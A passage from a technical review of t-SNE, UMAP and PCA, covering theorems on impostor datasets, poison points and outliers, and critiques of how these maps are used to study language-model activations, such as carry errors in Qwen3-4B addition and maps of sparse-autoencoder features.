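A dataset with the new distances always exists, because we can give each point its own extra axis and move it $\sqrt{C/2}$ along that axis. Any two points then differ on two of the new axes, which adds $C/2 + C/2 = C$ to their squared distance.

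For example, four points could form two pairs, with a squared distance of 1 within each pair and 9 between points from different pairs. At $\sigma^2=2$ (a perplexity of about 1.95), t-SNE assigns each point's partner a probability of $1/(1+2e^{-2})=0.79$ and each of the other two points a probability of 0.11. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 109. The difference is still 8, so the probabilities don't change.

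The silhouette score measures how much weaker the clusters have become. For each point, let a be the average distance to the rest of its cluster and b the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all points. Tight, distant clusters score close to 1, and clusters with no separation score about 0. For the original pairs, a = 1 and b = 3, so the score is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. After the addition, a = 10.05 and b = 10.44, so the score falls to 0.04, although the t-SNE solutions are identical.

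### Impostor datasets

Bergam and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any dataset divided into clusters and any fraction, however small, there is an impostor dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original score and which has exactly the same t-SNE solutions at every perplexity. A solution here is a stationary map, in which the forces on every point balance. In the extreme case, a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 is a solution for datasets with scores arbitrarily close to 0. Similar theorems hold for two other standard measures of cluster strength.

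The team also built an impostor of a real gene dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. They shrank the squared distances between cells, added a constant, and used classical MDS to find points with the new distances. The t-SNE maps of the impostor and the real cells were practically indistinguishable, although the clusters in the impostor data were much weaker.

Most of the usual scores for maps would not detect this. Trustworthiness, continuity and neighbour recall depend only on the order of the distances in the data, and adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change that order. The map therefore gets the same scores whether it is compared with the real dataset or the impostor.

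With PCA, the reader does get a warning, because the plot keeps its general arrangement but shows a smaller share of the variance. The addition causes this by raising the eigenvalue of every axis in classical MDS by C/2. In the four-point example, the first axis's share of the variance falls from 89 per cent to 37 per cent, close to the 33 per cent it would hold if all three axes were equal.

The impostor's clusters are weak but real. In the four-point example, each point's nearest neighbour is still its partner. Groups that are easy to tell apart can also have a low silhouette score. For example, two of the Gaussian clouds described above, in 10,000 dimensions with centres 10 apart, have typical distances of 141.4 within a cloud and 141.8 between clouds, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.0025. Yet along the line through their centres, the clouds are ten standard deviations apart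 and hardly overlap. The theorem therefore shows that you can't tell from a t-SNE map how far apart clusters are relative to their width, but it doesn't show that t-SNE creates clusters from random data.

The cancellation can even be useful. In high dimensions, independent noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and that amount cancels out in t-SNE. When Bergam and colleagues drew points from two Gaussian clouds and raised the dimension from 250 to 4,000, the distances became more alike but the maps hardly changed.

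The same property makes t-SNE unstable when all distances are nearly equal. Points that are all equally far apart form a regular simplex, such as a tetrahedron with equal sides. Shrinking any dataset and adding a constant to its squared distances can bring it arbitrarily close to a regular simplex without changing its t-SNE solutions. So every possible t-SNE map is a solution for some dataset that is almost a regular simplex, and two datasets whose squared distances agree to within 1 per cent can have completely different maps. The team demonstrated this with 200 points. However, they chose the tiny changes in distance to produce particular maps, and random changes would be unlikely to form such consistent patterns.

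Running PCA before t-SNE discards most of the extra axes, so the constant no longer cancels exactly. But in tests on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps after PCA.

### A single added point and hidden outliers

t-SNE can also hide clusters that are there. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. They then added a single "poison point" at the mean of the data. The clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA plot still showed them. The effect persisted with 5,000 points.

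One point can do this because, in high dimensions, the points in a cloud are farther from each other than from the cloud's centre. If each axis has variance 1, the squared distance between two points in the same cloud is about 4,000, while the squared distance from a point to the centre is about 2,000. When the clouds are fairly close together, a point midway between them is therefore the nearest neighbour of most of the others. t-SNE gives it a large share of their affinity and pulls them all towards it.

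The team proves that t-SNE can lose all of a dataset's cluster structure at perplexity 1, where it considers only each point's nearest neighbour. They construct a dataset of equidistant points, which has no clusters, and another with two clusters and a silhouette score of at least 0.42. Adding one point to each gives the two datasets the same t-SNE solutions. The evidence for the higher perplexities that people normally use comes from experiments.

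One of these experiments used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. The language model RoBERTa turned each article into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 poison points, each an average of a cluster centre and several random articles, roughly halved the silhouette score of the topics on the t-SNE map. With 1,100 distant outliers instead, the clusters on the map didn't deteriorate.

t-SNE draws distant outliers near the other points, so they do little damage. How extreme an outlier is can be measured by dividing the gap between it and all the other points by the diameter of those other points, or by 1 if their diameter is smaller. For large datasets, this ratio is at most about 3.27 in any stationary t-SNE map, however extreme the outlier is in the data. The limit exists because a point's neighbour probabilities add up to 1 even when all its neighbours are far away, which guarantees the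 point a minimum total affinity. Repulsion fades with distance on the map, so the attraction would pull a very distant point back.

In practice, the ratio on t-SNE maps was rarely above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. A t-SNE map is therefore an unreliable way to find a few unusual activations.

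### Points spread over a high-dimensional sphere

Li and Mossel study the best possible t-SNE map of nearly equidistant data. If all distances in the data are exactly equal, so are all the affinities $p_{ij}$. A perfect map would then need equal similarities $q_{ij}$, and therefore equal distances between all its points. At most three points in a plane can all be the same nonzero distance apart, so a perfect map of four or more data points must put them all in the same place.

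Their main theorem extends this to random points on a sphere. For two points x and y on the unit sphere,

$$\|x-y\|^2=2-2\,x\cdot y.$$

In high dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so $x\cdot y$ is close to 0 and nearly all squared distances are close to 2. The best t-SNE solution then provably puts almost all the points inside a ball whose radius shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. The theorem holds when every point has the same fixed Gaussian width and the number of points grows with the number of dimensions at a specified rate.

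The theorem is about the global minimum of t-SNE's loss function, but gradient descent may stop at a local minimum. Standard t-SNE also doesn't use a fixed width. With a perplexity of 30 and 1,000 nearly equidistant points, it shrinks the widths until small differences in distance matter, so the affinities are no longer nearly equal.

Li and Mossel ran t-SNE on 1,000 points with a perplexity of 30. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, the map became very small during early exaggeration and then expanded. In 100,000 dimensions, the final map was smaller than the one for 20 dimensions. These runs partly support the predicted collapse, but it affected the finished map only at an extreme number of dimensions. A reader would probably miss it, because plotting software usually enlarges a map to fill the frame.

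In another run, the team used 1,000 points from the 20-dimensional sphere whose first coordinate was above 0.74 or below −0.74, which left two opposite caps. t-SNE drew the caps as two clusters, as Arora and colleagues' theorem would suggest. But when the team coloured the points by their second coordinate, the colours were mixed within each cluster. A collapsing map can therefore still separate groups correctly, even when the arrangement inside each group means very little.

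The difference between the loss function and the program matters less for the impostor datasets. They have the same affinities as the original data, so they also have the same loss function, and the program takes the same steps if it starts from the same positions. The limit on outliers applies to any run that has reached a stationary map.

### What no flat map can preserve

Some of these failures would affect any method. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) start from a network whose links connect neighbours. They look for a map that places all neighbours less than some distance r apart and all other pairs at least αr apart. If α is 1, a reader could recover the whole network from such a map.

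For almost all networks with n points, the number of dimensions needed provably grows in proportion to log n. This holds even if α is less than 1, which allows some overlap between the distances of neighbours and non-neighbours. For ordinary straight-line distances and α = 1, the number needed grows in proportion to n.

If a point has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another, then for α = 1 all six must be drawn less than r from that point and at least r from each other. On a flat page, at most five points can meet both conditions. The poison point creates the same problem on a larger scale, because it is a neighbour of hundreds of points that are not all neighbours of one another.

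The result for "almost all networks" is less worrying than it sounds, because a typical network of this kind links each point to about half of the others, while t-SNE and UMAP usually work with a few dozen neighbours per point. For networks in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, the required dimension grows more slowly, though still at least as fast as log n / log log n. With a million points, 16 neighbours each and α = 1, the theorem's formula gives a minimum of about 2.5. A flat page has dimension 3 by the theorem's measure, so the formula doesn't rule out a flat map even at that size.

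When α is greater than 1, even random networks with fully connected clusters typically need a number of dimensions proportional to log n to preserve each point's exact list of neighbours. This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' result that t-SNE can show the clusters themselves, because that doesn't require exact neighbour lists.

Some networks, including chains and closed loops, are easy to draw, so a smooth line or ring of activations could have a faithful flat map. Snoeck and colleagues leave open what happens for manifolds in general, and how many neighbourhoods a flat map could preserve if it didn't have to preserve them all.

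Li and Mossel prove a related limit for random points on a high-dimensional sphere. No two of these points are close in the data, but any method that draws many of them in an area of fixed size must place almost every point very close to another, because there isn't enough room to keep them apart.

### Does the same apply to UMAP?

A similar cancellation occurs in UMAP, but for distances instead of squared distances. UMAP's link weights depend on $d_{ij}-\rho_i$, where $\rho_i$ is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour. Adding a constant c to every distance gives

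$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d_{ij}+c)-(\rho_i+c)}{\sigma_i}\right)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

The neighbour lists and the scale $\sigma_i$ also stay the same, so the network is identical. With the same random choices, UMAP draws the same map.

Adding a constant C to the squared distances doesn't cancel exactly. When C is large, however, each distance becomes approximately

$$\sqrt{d_{ij}^2+C}\approx\sqrt{C}+\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sqrt{C}}.$$

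The first term cancels, and UMAP's choice of scale absorbs the factor $2\sqrt{C}$. The resulting weights are almost the same as those calculated from squared distances. For four neighbours at distances 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, the weights change only from about 1, 0.62, 0.30 and 0.09 to about 1, 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05.

This agrees with what Bergam and colleagues found when they tried UMAP on the gene data and its impostor. The two maps looked alike, but the clusters were in different positions. UMAP was also very unstable on the 200 nearly equidistant points. A single poison point affected UMAP less than it affected t-SNE, though several could considerably change the clusters' shapes. UMAP also hid distant outliers, often placing them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE tended to put them at the edge.

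These UMAP results are experimental, and the team's theorems cover only t-SNE. No theorem about misleading clusters seems to have been published for UMAP, although the cancellation above is a short proof that adding a constant to every distance doesn't affect it. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (Yang, 2026) relates UMAP to spectral clustering, which groups points using eigenvectors calculated from a network. The link is exact only if a Gaussian replaces UMAP's usual similarity curve. The analysis takes the network as given, so it doesn't address whether the network exaggerates the clusters in the data. *The Theory behind UMAP?* (2026) notes that the original UMAP paper has no formal theorem to support its aim of preserving the manifold's topology.

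### When activations are nearly equidistant

The number of axes alone doesn't determine whether activations are nearly equidistant. What matters is how evenly the variance is spread over the axes. For a Gaussian cloud whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\ldots$, the standard deviation of the squared distances, divided by their mean, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{D}},\qquad D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

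D acts as an effective number of dimensions. It equals d when all d axes have the same variance and is close to 1 when one axis has nearly all the variance. The squared distances typically vary by about 4.5 per cent when D = 1,000, so the points are nearly equidistant, but by about 45 per cent when D = 10. Activations in a residual stream with thousands of axes can therefore be far from equidistant if a few directions hold most of the variance.

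The shape of a manifold also affects how much its distances vary. A flat ring has D = 2, and its distances range from almost zero to the full diameter. On the highly twisted rings that De and Chaudhuri describe, most pairs of points are about equally far apart, and only close neighbours are clearly nearer. A neighbour embedding can still follow such a ring locally, but the long distances contain little information for any map to preserve.

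Some language-model data are nearly equidistant, such as the Wikipedia paragraphs that de Bodt and colleagues mapped. The t-SNE and UMAP maps still showed topics among them, as one would expect if small but real differences between topics were added to a large, nearly constant distance.

Residual streams could behave the same way even without measurement noise, because a token's vector can encode many things besides the property a researcher is studying. If these vary almost independently from token to token, they add a similar amount to every squared distance, much like the extra axes in the impostor construction. t-SNE would largely ignore that amount and could draw wide gaps between groups that differ only slightly in the full space. Researchers can check for this by calculating the spread of pairwise distances and the silhouette score on the original activations. If the distances vary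 by only a few per cent, the gaps on the map are almost no evidence of how strongly the model separates the groups.

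## Residual streams drawn with PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Two recent studies applied these methods to transformers. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) surveys two older models, GPT-2 and LLaMA, to see what shapes their activations form. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why a small model makes mistakes when it adds three long numbers. It uses its maps to develop a theory of those mistakes, so the accuracy of the maps matters more than in the first study.

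### Six recording points in each block

Each layer of a transformer, also called a block, has two parts that add to the residual stream. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. A normalisation step rescales the input to each part. Ning and colleagues recorded six vectors per block: the outputs of the two normalisation steps, the attention and MLP outputs (each only a contribution to the stream), and the residual stream after each addition.

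The text came from books published before 1919. GPT-2 read 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, and LLaMA, in its version with 7 billion parameters, read 64 passages of 2,048. The team used PCA to shorten LLaMA's vectors from 4,096 numbers to 512 before drawing any maps. Many of the maps cover only the middle blocks, and the team calls its choice of where the middle starts and ends somewhat arbitrary. (The paper names GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, but numbers the blocks from 0 to 11, as in the smallest GPT-2.)

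UMAP contributed to only one of the findings, a separation between attention and MLP outputs, which PCA also showed. The findings about layers and token positions came from PCA alone.

### Very long vectors at the first token

In the middle layers of both models, the vector for the first token of a passage is far longer than the others. A few such vectors can ruin a PCA plot. The team ran PCA without subtracting the mean, to keep the origin in place, so the leading axis is the direction that captures the most of the vectors' total squared length. If the first vector in a passage is 100 times as long as each of the other 1,023, it accounts for 10,000/(10,000 + 1,023), or 91 per cent, of that total. The leading axis would then point almost exactly along that vector, and every other token would sit in a small cluster near the origin.

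When the team fed LLaMA each token in its vocabulary alone, in first place, the vast majority produced very long vectors, so the special marker that begins LLaMA's inputs does not fully explain them. The vectors become long after the first few blocks and shorten again in the last ones. Earlier work that the team cites found that these vectors can act as a constant bias term for the model.

Ning and colleagues dealt with the problem in three ways. They left the first token out of many maps, rescaled all vectors to length one for others, and used cosine distance, which compares only directions, in UMAP. Rescaling also kept the last blocks from dominating the plot, since vectors generally get longer from block to block. After rescaling, PCA showed a clear progression from early to late layers, which is unsurprising because each block only adds to the stream and so leaves it similar to before.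 But rescaling discards anything the model encodes in a vector's length.

### Attention and MLP outputs

The team's main finding is that attention outputs and MLP outputs from the middle blocks occupy different regions in both models. They believe nobody had documented this before.

PCA provides the firmer evidence. It projects points onto perpendicular axes, which can shrink the distances between them but never stretch them, so a gap on the plot is at least as large in the full space. The separation also persisted after rescaling, so it isn't just a difference in vector length. However, each point on these plots was an average over all 128 passages. Averaging that many cuts random variation by a factor of about 11, so the averages could be well separated even if many individual outputs overlapped.

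For UMAP, the team used individual outputs instead of averages. They fitted a map to 100,000 outputs and then placed a different 500,000 on it, and the attention and MLP outputs again occupied distinct regions. The plots are good evidence that the separation is real, because PCA and UMAP work on different principles and go wrong in different ways. They don't show its cause. If each part added roughly the same vector every time, that alone could separate the two kinds of output. GPT-2's attention and MLP parts have built-in constants that are added this way, though LLaMA's don't. Subtracting each part's average output before mapping would show whether anything else separates them.

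After a reviewer asked about stability, the team repeated the UMAP runs. The separation appeared every time, but LLaMA's maps sometimes had a few distant outliers that squeezed everything else into a small area. Three of the six maps they printed had this problem. The team searched 15 of the 64 passages for the outliers in one map and found them in two. In one passage, the only outlier among 90,068 vectors was an MLP output at a full stop. The other had 137, all attention outputs from one block and nearly all at vertical bars of the kind used to draw tables.

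The single outlier and one of the vertical-bar outliers had a cosine similarity of about 0.08, so they were almost perpendicular, yet UMAP drew them practically on top of each other. This may be because UMAP links every point to its nearest neighbour at full strength, which could pull two unusual points together even if they aren't similar.

Fitting the map to 500,000 outputs instead of 100,000 produced extreme outliers nearly every time, and a day of adjusting UMAP's settings didn't eliminate them. Ning and colleagues suspect that a few troublesome points among the 5.8 million cause the outliers. This is plausible if there are a few dozen such points. If there were 40, a random sample of 100,000 would miss them all about half the time, while a random sample of 500,000 would do so only about 3 per cent of the time.

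### The helix of positions

To study how the models represent a token's position in the text, the team averaged the residual stream over passages and middle layers, leaving one vector per position. They chose PCA here because UMAP "does not meaningfully preserve geometric shapes in Euclidean space". They kept six components and plotted all 15 pairs.

GPT-2's positions form a helix, a curve that circles round while it advances. Adam Scherlis and Adam Yedidia had already described this shape in 2022 and 2023, and its source is known. GPT-2 learns one vector for each position and adds it to the token's vector before the first block, so anyone can look for the helix in those learned vectors without running the model on any text. (Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, discussed below, trace a similar curve.)

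All 15 plots showed a clear pattern, and the team concludes that the curve extends through many dimensions. That is reasonable, but the waves are weaker evidence that GPT-2 uses a wave-like code. If the similarity of two positions depends mainly on how far apart they are, the principal components will be approximately waves, for the same reason that the evenly spaced neurons in De and Chaudhuri's model gave Fourier components. De Bodt and colleagues warn about a related effect, in which MDS and spectral methods bend data into horseshoes with no scientific meaning.

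LLaMA's earliest token positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud. The pattern disappears in the later components. LLaMA has no position vectors to inspect because it encodes position by rotating vectors inside the attention calculation, so the team couldn't tell whether the tail comes from those rotations. The tail could also arise because attention outputs grow more alike as the number of earlier tokens increases.

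### Adding three numbers in Qwen3-4B

Wen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, 10,000 problems that each asked for the sum of three 10-digit numbers. (The one sample problem they print has 12-digit numbers.) The model writes its answer from left to right, one digit per token. The team focused on the fifth digit and took the activation from the final layer, just before the model converts it into a choice of token. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so no mistake could result from an earlier one. They also selected problems so that carries of 0, 1 and 2 into the fifth digit were equally common.

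Two quantities determine each digit: the raw sum of its own column and the carry from the columns to its right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column has a raw sum of 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. The columns to its right add up to 151, so they carry 1, and the digit is 6. In general, the digit is the last digit of the raw sum plus the carry. The team also defines a carry potential,

$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\cdots,$$

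where $r_1$ is the raw sum of the next column to the right, $r_2$ that of the column after it, and so on. Here, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding it down gives the carry.

The UMAP map, made with cosine distance and 300 neighbours, shows ten clusters, which the team calls basins, one for each digit the model wrote. Each basin contains three strips, which the team calls fibres, one each for carries of 0, 1 and 2. The team traces paths between basins by following activations with the same raw sum. For example, when the raw sum is 1, carries of 0, 1 and 2 give the digits 1, 2 and 3, and the three groups of activations lie along a path through those basins.

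Correct answers cluster densely in the strips, while errors mostly lie in the sparse areas between basins or strips. From this, the team proposes that the model estimates the carry potential as a continuous quantity and that noise sometimes pushes the estimate past a whole number. The activation then moves along its path towards the next basin, and the model outputs a digit that is one too high or one too low.

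The strips could reflect the raw sum just as easily as the carry. Within one basin, the carry determines the last digit of the raw sum, at least for correct answers. A 3 with a carry of 0 must come from a raw sum ending in 3, and a 3 with a carry of 1 from a raw sum ending in 2. Colouring the map therefore can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Agreement between t-SNE and UMAP

As a robustness check, Wen and colleagues mapped the same activations with t-SNE and PCA. They scored the maps by trustworthiness with 50 neighbours:

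| Method | Trustworthiness | What the map shows |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.863 | Digit clusters only |
| t-SNE | 0.991 | Digit basins and carry strips |
| UMAP | 0.995 | Digit basins and carry strips |

They describe the match between t-SNE and UMAP as strong evidence that the structure is intrinsic to the residual stream. How strong it is depends on whether the two methods tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each method has a 95 per cent chance of showing carry strips if the strips are real, and a 30 per cent chance if they aren't. If the methods' errors are independent, two maps showing strips multiply the odds that the strips are real by (0.95/0.3)², or about 10. If the methods always produce the same result, the second map adds nothing, and the odds rise by a factor of only 3.2.

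t-SNE and UMAP are much closer to the second case. de Bodt and colleagues list preserving neighbours as the aim of both, and Damrich and colleagues treat them as two points on one spectrum of methods. According to *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020), multiplying t-SNE's attractive forces by about 4 gives a map of handwritten digits that looks like UMAP's.

t-SNE and UMAP also share known errors. Both broke Takaeda's closed loop of clusters. On the 3,450 human genotypes that de Bodt and colleagues mapped, both can place someone whose parents come from different continents inside one continent's cluster, whereas PCA placed people of mixed ancestry between the clusters. This error matters for the addition study, whose central claim is about points between clusters. If the methods tend to move such points into clusters, any that still appear between them would be somewhat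 more credible, but the map would be a poor guide to how many there are.

The strips are unlikely to come from UMAP's random sampling or an unlucky starting layout, since t-SNE also shows them and uses a different layout procedure. They probably reflect the lists of nearest neighbours in the data. A more direct test would be to count, without using the maps, how many of each activation's 50 nearest neighbours share its digit and carry.

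The trustworthiness scores aren't independent support, because they measure the same property that both algorithms are designed to preserve. They also barely depend on how the basins are arranged. With ten digits and three equally common carries, 10,000 activations would fall into 30 groups of about 330. If a map kept every group intact but scattered the groups over the page at random, most points would still have 50 true neighbours around them, and the score would stay near 1. Trustworthiness doesn't penalise tears either. The ring still scored 0.99 after being cut open. The score therefore can't test whether the paths run continuously from basin to basin.

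Wen and colleagues chose UMAP for the main figures partly because it scored slightly higher, but the difference is too small to matter. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) found that t-SNE generally had higher trustworthiness across five datasets. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data, the two methods had similar average trustworthiness, but UMAP's distances varied much more from map to map.

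Two UMAP maps of the addition data differ in whether the paths are continuous. To follow the activations through the layers, the team used Aligned UMAP, a variant that keeps each layer's map similar to the one before. In the late layers, it drew the paths as separate pieces. The team attributes the breaks to the variant's limit on how far points move between layers, and says that the ordinary map shows the intrinsic geometry. This may well be right, but the maps alone aren't enough to confirm it. The team gives a similar explanation for the addition of four numbers, where paths cross on the two-dimensional map but separate in a three-dimensional one.

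### Why PCA missed the strips

PCA's first two components held 9.76 and 8.22 per cent of the variance, about 18 per cent together. Such a low share shows only that the data need more than two axes, though Wen and colleagues take PCA's failure to show the strips as a sign that the structure is nonlinear. Ten clusters whose centres are all equally far apart have no curved structure, yet they fill nine dimensions evenly, so any two components hold 2/9, or 22 per cent, of the variance between the centres. Scatter within the clusters would lower that figure, so 18 per cent is close to what a model with ten distinct digits and no curved manifold might produce.

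Two principal components are also not the best that a linear method can do. PCA looks for the directions of greatest variance and knows nothing about carries. If the carry changes the activation only slightly compared with the digit, PCA will leave it for a later component. Plotting further pairs of components, as Ning and colleagues did, might have revealed it. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which de Bodt and colleagues describe as a supervised version of PCA, looks for it directly. Given labels for the groups, it finds the direction v that maximises

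$$\frac{v^{\top}S_B\,v}{v^{\top}S_W\,v},$$

where $S_B$ measures the spread of the group averages and $S_W$ the spread within groups. LDA is still a linear method, so its axes are traceable.

The team's results suggest that this would work. They trained linear probes, which are logistic regression classifiers that predict a label from an activation. The probes identified the carry with 96.8 per cent accuracy, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing, and the last digit of the raw sum with 98.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 per cent. The final layer therefore contains linear directions for both quantities, although the first two principal components don't show them.

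### The anchors and the final layer

The team added the model's unembedding vectors for the ten digits to the UMAP map as landmarks. The unembedding turns the last activation $h$ into a score for every token. For digit $d$, the score is $w_d\cdot h$, where $w_d$ is that digit's unembedding vector. In this experiment, the model always wrote the token with the highest score.

This makes the digit basins almost inevitable. The final activation must lie where the chosen digit has the highest score, and the boundary between 4 and 5 is the flat surface on which $(w_5-w_4)\cdot h=0$. A probe for the model's output scored 98.8 per cent, but the unembedding would score 100. The basins are therefore little evidence of how the model adds. Many errors should also lie near a boundary, because two digits have similar scores when the model is uncertain between them. The informative part of the claim is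 that errors connect groups with the same raw sum.

Wen and colleagues say that the landmarks don't change the geometry of the activations, and ten points among thousands can't alter the layout much. But a landmark's position on the map is weak evidence that it is close to the activations around it. UMAP links each landmark at full strength to the nearest activation, and the activations with the greatest cosine similarity to $w_3$ will mostly be ones that make the model write 3. The landmark for 3 would therefore land in the basin for 3 even if it were far from all of the activations.

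Up to layer 23, the map instead consists of ten large clusters for the previous digit, each divided into ten smaller ones that the team can't yet explain, and probes for the current digit do little better than chance. At layer 24, the clusters collapse into an ellipse and the probes' accuracy jumps. The paths appear only in later layers. Applying the unembedding directly to the activations doesn't recover the digit reliably until about layer 30, so the model has largely worked out the digit before its activations line up with the landmarks. The basins around the landmarks describe how the model reads out its answer, so a study of how it calculates the answer would have to look at layers 24 to 29.

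### Checks made without the map

Damrich and Hamprecht advise users to validate experimentally anything that UMAP suggests, and Wen and colleagues made several checks of this kind.

They measured cosine distances in the full 2,560-dimensional space. For each raw sum, they took the average activation of a middle group, such as correct 4s with a carry of 1, and plotted every activation's distance from it against the carry potential. The points formed a V, with the shortest distances in the middle, and the off-by-one errors lay in the transitions between groups. The pattern held for most raw sums but was irregular for those ending in 8 and 9, whose paths would have to cross from the digit 9 to 0. These distances are the best evidence for the order of the groups and the location of the errors, because no layout algorithm was involved. They are weaker evidence that the path is continuous, because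 three separate clusters in a row would also produce distances that are long, then short, then long.

The theory of a noisy carry potential makes a prediction that needs no activations at all. If the model's estimate of Φ has Gaussian noise of width σ, the chance of an off-by-one error is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where δ is the fractional part of Φ and Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z. With σ = 0.05, the error rate is 16 per cent when Φ is 0.05 above a whole number, 2 per cent when it is 0.1 above, and practically zero halfway between two whole numbers. The observed errors did peak near whole numbers, and the curve fitted them well (R² = 0.80, σ ≈ 0.05). The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT.

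A model could also produce those peaks with a simpler mechanism, using only the next column and always treating the carry into it as 1. If that column adds up to 9, the model predicts a carry and is wrong when no carry enters, which puts Φ between 0.9 and 1.0. If the column adds up to 8, the model predicts no carry and is wrong when a carry of 2 enters, which puts Φ between 1.0 and 1.1. All its errors occur when Φ is near a whole number, although it has no continuous estimate and no noise. Earlier work that the team cites found that language models look only a short way ahead for carries. The error rates support the claim that the model is less accurate on borderline carries, but not specifically the claim that it holds a continuous carry potential.

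The team also intervened on final-layer activations. They took the vector from the average of correct 4s with a carry of 1 to the average of correct 5s with a carry of 2, all from raw sums ending in 3, and added multiples of it to the activations. In the four examples described, two correct answers changed after a push of about 0.5 in either direction, a wrong 5 became a correct 4 after about −0.1, and a wrong 4 became a correct 5 after about 0.3. Errors therefore lie closer to the boundary than typical correct answers. But moving from the average 4 towards the average 5 just before the model outputs its digit should raise the score for 5 whatever the direction represents. Digit and carry change together along this path, so the experiment can't show that the model uses a carry direction. Applying the same push at layer 24, or using a direction that changes the carry but not the digit, would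 be a better test.

The last check tried to correct the model's mistakes. One probe read the raw sum from the final activation and another read the carry potential. If the model's digit didn't fit the two readings, allowing a tolerance of 0.1 in the potential, the program replaced it with the digit they implied. For comparison, the team trained a single probe to predict the correct digit and simply used its answer. The share of correct digits was as follows:

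| Model and task | Model alone | Single probe | Two probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 10-digit numbers | 86.3% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT, 10-digit numbers | 72.9% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, 12-digit numbers | 93.3% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

When the model writes the wrong digit, the activation often contains enough information to recover the right one. The program changes the written digit, not the activation, so it tests what a probe can read from the activation, although Wen and colleagues call this a causal validation of the paths. The single probe, which is built without any assumption about paths, did about as well or better. Qwen3-4B made 705 errors at the fifth digit, 657 of them off by one, and the two probes fixed 108 of the 705.

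A further comparison does support the team's view that carries are the weak point. When the program used the true carry with the probe's raw sum, 96.0 per cent of Qwen3-4B's digits were correct, compared with 90.5 per cent when it used the true raw sum with the probe's carry.

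## UMAPs of learned features and of a model in training

The maps discussed so far plot recorded states, such as a moment of brain activity, a cell's gene expression or a token's activation. Some researchers instead use UMAP to plot quantities they calculate from a trained model. Each point may be a direction that recurs in the model's activations, or it may describe how strongly different parts of the model help or hinder one prediction.

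### Maps of feature directions

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Each entry in the list is called a feature. The vector $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $f_i(x)$ is its strength in that activation, and $b$ is a constant. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one activation. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as keyboard shortcuts, but a list can contain millions of them, too many to read through.

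A feature UMAP has one point per feature. Its input is the features' directions $d_i$, so neighbouring points are usually features with similar directions. A reader who finds one interesting feature can therefore look near it for related ones. This use depends mainly on near neighbours, which UMAP preserves better than distances. Anthropic published such maps in its dictionary-learning papers, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), and other researchers then did the same.

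*Beyond Accuracy* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026) uses UMAPs of learned features to compare two models that detect suicidal thinking in Reddit posts, one trained on real posts and the other on a mix of real and synthetic posts that covered neglected topics. The paper uses the maps only for exploration, and measures how clearly a model represents a topic by the cosine distance between the average representation of posts on that topic and the average for unrelated posts. By this measure, the synthetic posts made topics such as immigration and financial crisis more distinct. Measuring this distance is sounder than comparing gaps on two maps, but it compares groups of posts, so it doesn't test whether the features form clusters.

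Some maps that look like UMAPs of feature directions are made from text explanations of the features instead. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents a tool for browsing 36,864 features of the small model SmolLM2. GPT-5 mini wrote a short explanation of each feature from the 16 passages that activated it most, a second model turned the explanations into vectors, and a hierarchical version of UMAP mapped those vectors. Two points are close if their explanations are similar, even if the model stores the features in unrelated directions.

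The tool also treats points far from any dense group as candidates for rare features. That can work, but Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP often places distant outliers deep inside clusters, so a reader could miss the rarest features.

### Does the arrangement of features matter?

In 2024, Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argued that UMAPs of features reveal something important about how models compute. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. In the hypothesis's simplest form, any nearly perpendicular arrangement would work, so a UMAP of the features should be "a random mess". Feature UMAPs instead contain rich structure, and Apollo Research concludes that a list of features and their meanings leaves out information that the model's computation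 probably depends on.

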